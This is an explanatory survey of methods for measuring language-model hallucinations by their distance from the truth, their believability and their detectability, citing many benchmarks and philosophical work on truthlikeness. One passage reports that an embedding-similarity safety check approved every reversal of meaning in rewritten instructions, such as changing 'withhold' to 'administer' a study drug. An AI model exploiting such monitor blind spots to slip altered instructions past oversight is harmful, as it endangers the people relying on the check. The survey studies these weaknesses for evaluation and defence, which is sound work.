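Distance is especially useful when almost no answer is exactly right. *Same Place, Different Answer* (Shah, Joshi and Joshi, 2026) asked models for the populations of 30 census tracts, small areas used in the US census. None of the tract estimates from the paper's two main models matched a published figure, so a right-or-wrong test would have marked every estimate wrong. But the median relative error was 15% for gpt-6.1-sol and 17% for grok-4.7, compared with 62% for crude estimates based on each tract's area and the county's average population density. The prompts asked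 for best estimates, so it is debatable whether these answers were hallucinations.

Shah and colleagues could also detect errors without knowing the true populations. Each tract consists of smaller "block groups", whose populations must add up to the tract's. The sums of the models' block-group estimates differed from the same models' tract estimates by a median of 12% to 13%. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because even the crude density estimate adds up perfectly.

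Medians can hide the worst errors. Nine errors of 10% and one of 1,000% have a median of 10% but a mean of 109%.

### How close is close enough

Many factual benchmarks use distance only to decide whether a number counts as correct. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revises the SimpleQA questions and gives numerical answers an acceptable range. Counts up to 50 generally have to be exact, while the margin is about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for quantities above 10,000. For example, 8,282 UN Volunteers served in 2019. The original automated judge rejected an answer of 8,333, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. That 1.9-point increase is larger than the 0.4-point gap between GPT-5 and o3 in the final results.

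Other evaluators leave the margin to the judge. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of knowledge about Nigeria, the judge's instructions are to accept numbers that are "the same or very close", with two examples but no stated limit. A formula is easier to check. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) accepts an answer if

|*y* − *x*| ≤ max(*r*|*x*|, *a*),

where *r* is a relative margin of at least 1%. The fixed margin *a* is for quantities that can be close to zero, where a percentage of the true value would allow almost no error. The researchers also tried margins from a quarter to ten times the original size. No two models changed places between the original margins and margins five times as wide, so the ranking did not depend on a fine choice of tolerance.

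A tolerance ignores all distance beyond its limit. An answer of 8,400 volunteers is as wrong as an answer of 8 million.

### Categories

An evaluator can define a numerical distance between names by arranging them in a tree. For example, cities belong to countries, countries to continents, and continents to the world. The *lowest common ancestor* of two cities is the smallest group that contains both, and its height in the tree measures how far apart they are. If a company has its headquarters in Lyon, the answer "Marseille" is at distance 1 because both cities are in France. "Munich" is at distance 2 because it shares only a continent with Lyon, and "Lima" is at distance 3. Another method counts the steps from one city up to the common group and down to the other, which gives 2, 4 and 6.

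The choice of tree can matter more than the choice of formula. Strasbourg, in France, is just across the Rhine from Kehl, in Germany, and more than 500 km from Nice. A tree that groups cities by country nevertheless puts Strasbourg closer to Nice than to Kehl. That might suit a question about tax law, but distance in kilometres would be better for a question about travel.

Before chatbots became common, researchers used such trees to study image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) compared well-known classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It measured each mistake by the height of the lowest common ancestor in WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns. Newer classifiers made far fewer mistakes than older ones, but their mistakes were, on average, almost as far from the truth.

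Bertinetto and colleagues also trained classifiers to make mistakes that were closer to the correct answer. One version reduced the mean distance per mistake from 6.97 to 6.58, but its error rate rose from 31.6% to 37.2%. If correct answers count as distance zero, its mean distance over all photographs rose from 2.20 to 2.45 because it made more mistakes.

The organisers of the ImageNet contest had dropped hierarchical distance years earlier because it ranked the entrants in the same order as the ordinary error rate. The choice of denominator helps explain why. An average over all photographs counts every correct answer as zero, so it tends to follow the error rate. An average over mistakes alone provides new information but leaves out how many mistakes there were, so an evaluator needs to report the error rate beside it.

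*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) applied hierarchical distance to language models. The models read hospital discharge summaries and assigned codes from SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary arranged as a hierarchy. For each code that was real but wrong, the researchers counted the steps to the right one. But between 11% and 19% of the codes that models produced without a search tool did not exist. As with an invented court case, the distance from a nonexistent code to the truth can't be measured, so evaluators have to report these errors separately.

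Specific answers can also look worse than vague ones. An Amazon program had the longest distances. It tried to work out from context which illness the word "disease" referred to, while other systems chose the general code for disease. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a rival program, and they used that program to prepare many of the reference codes, so the distances partly measure how far each system departs from that program's level of detail.

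### The theory of truthlikeness

Many statements are neither numbers nor entries in a tree. Philosophers call closeness to the truth *truthlikeness*, and since the 1960s they have studied what makes one false statement closer to the truth than another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), saying that the solar system has 9 planets is false, but much closer to the truth than saying it has 9 billion. *Supplement to Truthlikeness* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) distinguishes being similar to the truth from seeming to be true, so truthlikeness is separate from believability.

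Karl Popper, the first philosopher to treat the problem seriously, considered one theory closer to the truth than another if it had more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false ones without losing any true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory could be closer to the truth than another by this definition. Adding a truth *t* to a theory that implies a falsehood *f* also adds a new false consequence, "*f* and *t*". Removing a false consequence likewise removes some true ones.

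Tichý proposed counting errors in basic facts instead, an approach that Graham Oddie later developed. Suppose the weather has only three features and is actually hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" has one error, "cold, dry and windy" has two, and "cold, dry and still" has three.

A vaguer report leaves several kinds of weather possible, and we can score it by averaging their distances from the truth. "It is hot" allows four kinds of weather with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, so its distance is 1. An abstention allows all eight kinds, so its distance is 1.5. By this measure, a full report with one error is better than an abstention, and a full report with two errors is worse. The scoring rules in the previous section don't distinguish between wrong answers in this way.

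Critics of averaging object that it can place a true statement further from the truth than a less informative true statement, which violates Popper's principle that more informative truths are closer. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reason to doubt this principle. "There are 8 or 20 planets" is more informative than "there are 8 planets, or between 10 and 20", but it is hard to see why it should be closer to the truth.

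Hedged claims need another measure. The Brier score squares the difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Philosophers still disagree about how this kind of accuracy relates to truthlikeness. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, defends a unified approach to both.

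### Miller's objection

Miller objected that the number of errors depends on the vocabulary. In his example, weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is either both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether the weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new words seem to describe the same eight kinds of weather. But counting errors in the new words reverses the ranking.

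| Report | Errors | The same report in the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Logic alone can't justify treating "rainy" as simple and "Minnesotan" as an artificial compound. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "both hot and Minnesotan, or neither".

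Some philosophers reply that certain properties really are more basic than others, and that only these should count. But nobody can estimate how close a theory is to the truth without first finding out which properties these are. Science might help, for example by discovering which properties are involved in cause and effect.

Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. In his view, a possibility is partly defined by which others differ from it in a single feature, and those others are not the same in the two vocabularies. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. It implies that two groups of forecasters could live through the same weather and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

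The same problem arises with ordinary words. Suppose a composer lived from 1900 to 1960. Model A gives the dates as 1910 to 1970, and model B gives them as 1910 to 1960. An evaluator who checks the years of birth and death finds two errors in A's answer and one in B's. If the evaluator checks the year of birth and the age at death instead, A has one error, because its dates still give the correct age of 60, and B has two. Under Thomson and Reiter's rule of choosing the reading with fewer mistakes, each model has one error, so they tie.

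Neither way of describing a life is artificial, so looking for basic properties doesn't help us choose between them. An evaluator can reasonably choose the features that users care about, such as age at death for someone studying longevity. But a magnitude score means little unless the evaluator chooses the features, units and tree before seeing the results, and publishes those choices. Otherwise the evaluator could pick whichever description favours a particular model.

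### Partial credit

Many evaluators give partial credit on a scale with a few steps instead of calculating how far an answer is from the truth. Jackson and colleagues, for example, use a "partially correct" grade, but only for accurate answers that aren't detailed enough. If the truth is 24.8, they would grade both 28 and 280 as incorrect.

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, use a finer scale. Their benchmark, GAMUT, asks questions about photographs, such as how to prepare the dish shown, and checks each response against a list of facts. A fact scores 1 if the response includes it, 0.5 if the response is right but imprecise (the genus of a plant but not its species), 0 if it is missing and −2 if the response contradicts it. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of facts in these four groups, the score is

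(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*).

A response that includes 6 of 10 facts and omits the rest scores 0.6, while one that includes 7 and contradicts 3 scores 1/13, or about 0.08. Chen and colleagues calculate this score separately for essential, valuable and background facts, and give the essential ones the most weight. But every contradiction within a group carries the same penalty, so mistaking a plant for one from a related genus is penalized as much as calling it a mushroom.

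Answers can also be true but vague. Yona (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, points out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to the question of when Barack Obama was born, and scores answers for informativeness as well as accuracy. The answer "August 5, 1961" is false but only one day off. The true answer "1961" leaves open 365 dates, which are on average 94 days from the right one. "1961" therefore scores better if only true answers get credit, but "August 5, 1961" scores better if answers are judged by their average distance from the right date.

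The size of the steps between scores also affects how models rank. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) tests models on Vietnamese exams in which some questions ask candidates to judge four statements. Four correct judgements earn 1 point, but two earn only 0.25. A model that judges all four statements correctly on one question and none on another therefore scores 1 point, while a model that judges two correctly on each scores 0.5, even though both judged four statements correctly in total.

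Some scales mix distance with other properties. On the scale in *ERRORQUAKE*, the wrong decade for a less prominent event scores 1, while the wrong year for a major event scores 2. These scores may be sensible overall grades, but they don't measure how far each statement is from the truth.

### Similarity between embeddings

For longer answers, evaluators can use software to estimate how similar two texts are. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts about similar things usually have similar embeddings. If **u** and **v** are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine similarity is

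**u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts) is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about industrial maintenance, uses embeddings to rank wrong answers by their distance from the right one. Born and colleagues used them to give partial credit for wrong medical codes, which raised the score of GPT-5.2, equipped with a search tool, from 12% to 41%. They suggest this scoring may show more accurately whether a model found the right meaning. But it may be too generous, because opposite conditions such as hyperkalaemia (too much potassium in the blood) and hypokalaemia (too little) appear in similar medical texts.

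Negation causes similar problems. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their similarity is 0.96, but negating one of them gives a similarity of 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to programs learning embeddings from the words that surround each word. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" share nearly all their words. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding programs failed to rate a sentence as much more similar to its paraphrase than to its negation.

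In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning. One rewrite that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. Changes to quantities were even harder to catch. In one set of examples, a sentence with an altered quantity or unit scored as more similar to the original than a faithful rewrite did in about 93% of comparisons. Frias also tested a ready-made tool for grading answers, which accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding program.

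These test sets were small and had a single annotator. The best embedding programs also did fairly well when Frias kept shared wording equal, rating a paraphrase closer than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. In ordinary writing, though, a reversal often changes one word, while a paraphrase changes most of them. Switching to a better embedding program did not fix the safety check, and neither did a correction for shared wording when Frias tried it on new examples.

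Embeddings also make it hard to follow the rule of publishing the features behind a magnitude score, because an evaluator can name the embedding program but can't list the features that most affect its output. It is easier to disclose how numbers, units and negations are scored, because the evaluator can extract them from both texts and compare them directly before using embedding similarity for the rest.

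## Measuring how believable or outlandish a false statement is

Readers usually don't have the correct answer that an evaluator uses to measure how far a statement is from the truth, so they have to judge from what they already know whether the statement looks likely.

### Why model errors tend to be believable

In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, John D. Cook writes that a model that gets the capital of Illinois (Springfield) wrong might answer Chicago, but wouldn't answer Seattle. Models are trained to produce likely text, so their output is, in Cook's words, "plausible by construction". Chicago is a natural mistake for people too. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025), which describes an experiment on how people recall capitals, treats it as the intuitive wrong answer.

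Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, measured how often a wrong answer is still the right kind of thing, such as the name of a country when the question asks which country a landmark is in. They asked four small models factual questions and collected 13,960 answers that did not match the reference. An automated judge with web search rated 80.9% of these as plausible in this sense, with a range of 78.5% to 84.9% across the models.

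Wrong answers were plausible more often for some types of question than for others. Lu and colleagues tested how well a single formula could turn a model's internal representation of a subject, such as a landmark, into its representation of the answer, such as the landmark's country. The better the formula worked for a type of question, the more often the wrong answers were plausible. Their explanation is that a model can narrow the answer down to countries without identifying the right one. They acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

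A model can also give a believable wrong answer when it knows the facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted two similar scientists except for one detail that ruled out one of them. They then asked models which scientist each description was about. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time. In 61% of those cases, it answered correctly when asked separately about that detail for each scientist.

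Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are common in training text, but this remains a hypothesis because they could not inspect the training data. They also asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many recommended walking, even though the car has to be there, presumably because short distances are usually associated with walking. Fame alone doesn't explain the errors about scientists, since models erred less often when the wrong candidate was more famous.

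### Plausibility as a probability

The plausibility of a statement for a given reader is the probability *p* that the reader would give it before checking. Its outlandishness can then be defined as its *surprisal*:

*s* = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*

Surprisal is measured in bits. A statement that the reader considers 50% likely to be true has a surprisal of 1 bit, and halving that probability adds another bit.

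In a study described by MIT News, researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Only a third of a group of MIT students correctly said no, according to RetailWire. The share of a group that believes a claim is not the same as one person's degree of belief, but if a typical student gives this false claim a probability of 2/3, its surprisal is 0.6 bits. A geography teacher who knows that the capital is Harrisburg might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a surprisal of about 10 bits.

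An evaluator who reports one figure for a mixed audience has to choose how to average. For nine such students and one teacher, the average probability is 60%. Their average surprisal is 1.5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of only 35%, because the teacher's strong disbelief has more weight in that average. The average probability is the better guide to how many people the claim might mislead, since the teacher's doubt doesn't protect students who never speak to her.

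Surprisal has a drawback: it makes any precise statement look outlandish. To someone who knows nothing about Adam Kalai, the claim that his birthday is 3 July has a probability of about 1 in 365 and a surprisal of 8.5 bits, nearly as high as the teacher's figure for Philadelphia. But nobody would find the date strange. An evaluator can correct for this by comparing the claim with the answer that the reader considers most likely:

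relative surprisal = log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>best</sub> / *p*)

Here *p*<sub>best</sub> is the probability of that most likely answer. The birthday now scores zero because every other date is about equally likely. Philadelphia still scores about 10 bits for the teacher.

### Ratings, model probabilities and embeddings

The most direct way to estimate plausibility is to ask people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) uses a five-point scale: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. It also reports that explanations written by language models sway both human and model ratings. Raters may therefore judge a claim differently by itself than in a response that argues for it. To measure how believable a claim is in practice, evaluators should show the whole response to raters who know about as much as the intended readers.

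Automated judges are cheaper, but their instructions may define plausibility differently from how most readers would. In the study by Lu and colleagues, one model said that Nike developed the iISO flash shoe, a mount for camera flashes. Nike is a real company that makes products, so the answer is of the right type, but a photographer would find it absurd. Another model named the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father as "Salomon Menuhin". Under the judge's instructions, this was implausible because no publicly known person has that name, yet most readers would find it believable. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 87% of a sample of 120 answers, but they were applying the same instructions.

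A language model can also supply the probability directly, by assigning one to each successive word or piece of a word. The surprisals add up to a total for the text. This method takes little computation and is repeatable, but longer sentences usually get higher totals, and rewording a claim changes its total. An evaluator can reduce these problems by keeping the sentence fixed ("The capital of Illinois is…") and comparing only the names that could complete it.

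The harder problem is that the model's knowledge differs from the reader's. Using the model that made the error is especially risky, because it has already produced the false answer as likely text. Hu and colleagues tested three methods that use a small Llama model's uncertainty to find its errors about scientists. Given a wrong answer and a right one, these methods rated the wrong one as more suspicious only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

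Models also differ in what makes them accept a false claim. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) added false citations to false claims. Two small models hallucinated much more often with random citations than with citations on a related subject. The paper suggests that plausible citations are better at misleading stronger models, which can tell whether a citation is likely to be real.

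A third method uses embeddings to compare a false answer with a correct one, and treats the false answer as more outlandish the less similar the two are. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, shows how much the result depends on where the false answers come from. Many test sets contain false answers that a model wrote on request, as ChatGPT did for HaluEval. Marín suspected that such answers carry traces of the instruction to write something false, so had a non-expert answer 212 questions on subjects including medicine, finance and programming from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote false answers to the same questions.

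Marín then took each pair of answers, one correct and one false, and labeled as false the one whose embedding was less similar to the question's. Random guessing would be right half the time. The ranges below cover four embedding programs.

| Source of the false answers | How often the rule was right | Average similarity of false and correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |
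| A person writing from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to be plausible | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |

The rule did well on HaluEval because many of the false answers there looked little like the correct ones. It did much worse on the more realistic answers. Its accuracy also varied by subject, at only 57% in fields where answers follow a set form, such as programming, and 88% for general facts about how the world works. For example, one false programming answer used the vocabulary of a correct one but described GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows with a shared value, as a way to split a query between computers.

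On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the rule did worse than guessing because false answers tended to be more similar to the questions than true ones. This may be partly a matter of style, since the true answers in that set are longer and more hedged. Marín's own test set is small and reflects how one English speaker makes things up, so the 69–78% is only a rough guide to how well the rule works on real hallucinations.

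Sinha (2025, *The Semantic Illusion*) found HaluEval much harder than Marín did. A detector set to catch 95% of HaluEval's false answers also flagged every correct one. It raised no false alarms on another test set, where the false answers were correct answers to other questions. Sinha compared answers with source documents instead of questions and needed a single cut-off for the whole test set, which may explain some of the disagreement with Marín. Both results suggest that embeddings can pick out off-topic answers but can't reliably rank the believable ones.

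### Requests for things that do not exist

A model is also a reader, and a user's request may contain a believable falsehood. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested whether models that write computer code would notice. They wrote 270 requests that looked like ordinary programming tasks, most of which nobody could carry out as stated, in three families:

- *Theoretical impossibilities* contradict a mathematical result or themselves. One request was to count exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory however many there are.
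- *Plausible nonexistent entities* are invented packages, functions and features with believable names. One request was to speed up a website with "express-fastrouter", a package that does not exist.
- *Typos, transplants and open tasks* include misspelled package names, requests to use a package in the wrong programming language, and classic problems with a changed detail that makes the textbook answer wrong.

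The researchers also wrote 91 solvable requests, each a slightly edited version of an unsolvable one, to catch models that refused everything. They collected one response to each request from each of 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses using a note that explained what was wrong with each request. A model that warned of the problem but wrote the code anyway still counted as hallucinating, while one that silently corrected a typo counted as correct. Claude's grades matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 responses.

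Overall, models hallucinated in 54% of their responses to the 270 requests and refused in 31%. The rest were sound answers, such as code with the typo fixed. Models wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 responses to the solvable requests, so they rarely refused out of general caution. The next table gives hallucination rates by number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), as a share of all responses in each family.

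| Parameters | Number of models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent entities | Typos, transplants and open tasks | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The smallest models did almost equally badly on the first two families. The largest were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities but still accepted most of the invented names. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. In one response, it gave installation instructions, settings and a security tip for a package called "dotenv-vault-lite". Such errors can be dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models accept.

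Models hallucinated far less often when the request contained a visible error. They hallucinated on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, but on 94% of those with a correctly spelled, invented JavaScript package. The rate also varied with the tone of the request, from 64% when it asked for an example for internal documents to 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language, although these framings came with different tasks.

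The groups in the table differ in more than size. The smallest models are also among the oldest, and the researchers ran every model up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form. They regard the two gpt-oss models as the cleanest comparison because these share a training recipe and differ mainly in size.

| Model | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent entities | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
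| gpt-oss 20B | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The larger model was slightly better on theoretical requests and no better with invented names, which fits the wider pattern. But only 118 requests were theoretical, so the difference between 0.30 and 0.26 comes from about five responses. The comparison is better evidence that size did not help with invented names than that it helped with theory.

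One large model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on only 31% of the plausible nonexistent entities. However, on 28 of all 361 requests, including 8 solvable ones, it reached its output limit while still reasoning and never gave an answer. Dasu and colleagues did not test closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better. A model that can look up names in a package registry can also easily avoid these errors.

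About two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning, and in another 19% the model expressed doubt but wrote the code anyway. These shares are approximate, because the judge's labels for the type of behaviour matched the human labels only 67% of the time. About 43% of the hallucinations used only real packages and would probably run, but the comments or explanation misstated what the code could do.

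### Errors that look absurd

Even the strongest models sometimes make mistakes that a child might notice. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark at Google to measure these mistakes. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and have "shock value", meaning that a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

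The researchers started with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and wrote variants with different names, details or layouts. Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers dropped the question if fewer than three got it right. After further checks, they had 544 questions in 136 families of four. People answered the remaining original questions correctly 91% of the time, typically in about a minute.

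Each of 18 models then answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the probability that four of them picked at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 things from *n*. Six correct answers give a score of 1, but five give only 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are correct. Kelly and colleagues use the average of this figure as their main measure of consistency.

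| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure of consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Some of that gap comes from refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures although they are not false statements. With refusals and a few cut-off answers excluded, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on consistency.

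A low consistency score partly reflects how strict the test is. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, a single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give it a consistency score of only about 70%. Its actual score is far higher because it repeatedly gets the same few questions wrong.

An automated judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical and verbal ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

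An absurd error can be close to the truth. In about 40% of the cases the judge examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. If a model counts five mugs in a picture of four, the error is small. It looks ridiculous to someone who can see the picture, but anyone else has no reason to doubt it. John D. Cook argues more generally that when AI output looks unreasonable to someone, that person has context the model lacked.

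The benchmark can't show how common absurd errors are in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that earlier models had answered incorrectly. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable than models, because the best models made fewer errors on a single try than the volunteers, and nobody asked the volunteers the same question repeatedly.

### Are believable errors a good sign?

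As models improve, believable errors may make up a larger share of the remaining errors. The results from Dasu and colleagues fit this pattern. If there were equal numbers of requests from the first two families, plausible nonexistent entities would account for 51% of the smallest models' errors and 66% of the largest models'. However, a beginner may see nothing outlandish in a theoretical impossibility, such as a request to count items with fixed memory.

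This shift can be read optimistically as a sign of knowledge. A model that gives Chicago as the capital of Illinois has at least learned which state Chicago is in, while one that answers "Seattle" may not have. But a believable error can still be large and harmful, such as mistaking a weekly dose of methotrexate for a daily one.

On a more pessimistic view, outlandish errors are useful because they remind people to check. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that users tend to overestimate how reliable models are, and that fluent text encourages them to mistake plausibility for knowledge. Sinha compared 30 false answers from each of two test sets and argues that better models produce errors that are harder to spot. In biographies by the older GPT-3, 73% of the errors were invented facts, while 87% of ChatGPT's errors in HaluEval were subtle distortions. This is weak evidence of a trend,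 because GPT-3 made its errors without being asked to, while ChatGPT was told to write false answers.

In the code study, believable errors made up a larger share of the total in larger models, but they fell from 88 per hundred requests for nonexistent entities in the smallest models to 61 in the largest. If a programmer caught half of the smallest models' errors, 44 would get through. The largest models would let more through only if the programmer caught fewer than 28% of theirs. The pessimistic view therefore requires readers to become much less vigilant, and only experiments with readers can show whether they do.

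Outlandishness is also an unreliable warning, because some true statements sound absurd. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) includes a quiz question on whether a typical person is more likely to win the US Powerball lottery or to die on a one-mile car trip to buy the ticket. The correct answer is dying on the trip. Suppose a model makes 900 true claims and 100 false ones, and a reader finds 5% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones outlandish. Rejecting everything that sounded outlandish would discard 45 true claims and 40 false ones. Looking up those 85 claims would be better, but the other 60 false claims would still go unchecked.

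## Whether readers and automated checkers notice the error

An error's detectability, *D*(*s*, *r*, *e*), is the probability that a reader notices it. This depends on the statement *s*, the reader *r* and the effort *e* the reader puts into checking. A geography teacher knows at once that Philadelphia isn't the capital of Pennsylvania, while a student may find out only by looking it up. Surprisal reflects only the reader's first reaction, before any search.

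A checker's access to evidence can matter more than its method. Hu and colleagues tested several kinds of checker on a small Llama model's answers about scientists. Uncertainty-based methods did little better than guessing at finding errors. Programs that read the model's internal activity rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 57% to 66% of the time, while a checker that could read full profiles of the scientists did so 81% of the time.

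### Hits and false alarms

A reader who flags every sentence catches every error, so the share of errors caught means little by itself. An evaluator needs both the *hit rate* *H*, which is the share of false statements that the reader flags, and the *false-alarm rate* *F*, which is the share of true statements that the reader flags.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates a reader's ability from their suspicion. *Sensitivity* is how well the reader can tell false statements from true ones. The *criterion* is how suspicious a statement must look before the reader flags it. A common measure of sensitivity is

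*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reader who flags 80% of false statements and 10% of true ones has a *d*′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Suppose the same reader becomes more suspicious without getting any better at telling true from false, and now flags 30% of true statements. The hit rate rises to about 95%. An evaluator who reported only hits would conclude that the reader had improved.

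*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies the same theory to the model that gives the answers. A model may hallucinate because it can't distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, or because its threshold for answering is too low.

As errors become rarer, a larger share of the statements that readers and automated checkers flag are actually true. If a reader flags 80% of false statements and 10% of true ones, two-thirds of the flags are correct when 20% of statements are false, but only about one in seven when 2% are. Readers therefore have a reason to stop checking as models improve, even if the remaining errors are just as easy to spot.

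### The undetected-error rate

The undetected-error rate combines frequency with detectability:

undetected-error rate = error rate × (1 − detection probability).

Suppose 10% of model A's statements are false and its readers catch 80% of the errors. Only 4% of model B's statements are false, but its errors are more believable, so readers catch 30% of them. The table shows what happens to 1,000 statements from each model if readers also doubt 10% of the true ones.

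| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 100 | 40 |
| False statements caught | 80 | 12 |
| False statements unnoticed | 20 (2.0%) | 28 (2.8%) |
| True statements doubted | 90 | 96 |
| Statements to look up | 170 | 108 |

Model B makes 40 errors and Model A makes 100, but readers miss a larger number of B's. If readers caught half of B's errors, they would miss the same number from each model. If nobody checks the output, as when a program passes it straight to a customer, B is clearly better because it makes fewer errors. Even a careful reader has more work with A, which gives that reader 62 more statements to look up.

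Evaluators need to measure the detection probability on the same model's errors, using readers similar to the intended audience. An evaluator who measured a detection probability of 80% for model A and assumed the same for model B would predict an undetected-error rate of 0.8% for B, less than a third of the real rate.

### Older models and the people who checked them

Much of the concern about unnoticed errors began with models that are now several generations old. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the latest from 2023. They gave the models sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule, each in 15 wordings. They classified about 4.2 million responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

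Early models often failed to answer. Later models, which were larger and trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers but also more plausible wrong ones. In the GPT family, such avoidance almost disappeared with GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues measured the trend by dividing the number of incorrect answers by the number of incorrect or avoidant answers, which is nearly the same as the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate.

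Some of the avoidant responses that disappeared were useless to users. In the early models, these were often text that nobody could interpret as an answer, and few were admissions of ignorance. A model that learns to follow instructions stops producing gibberish whether or not it learns to recognise its limits. But readers can recognise gibberish as useless more easily than they can recognise a plausible answer as wrong.

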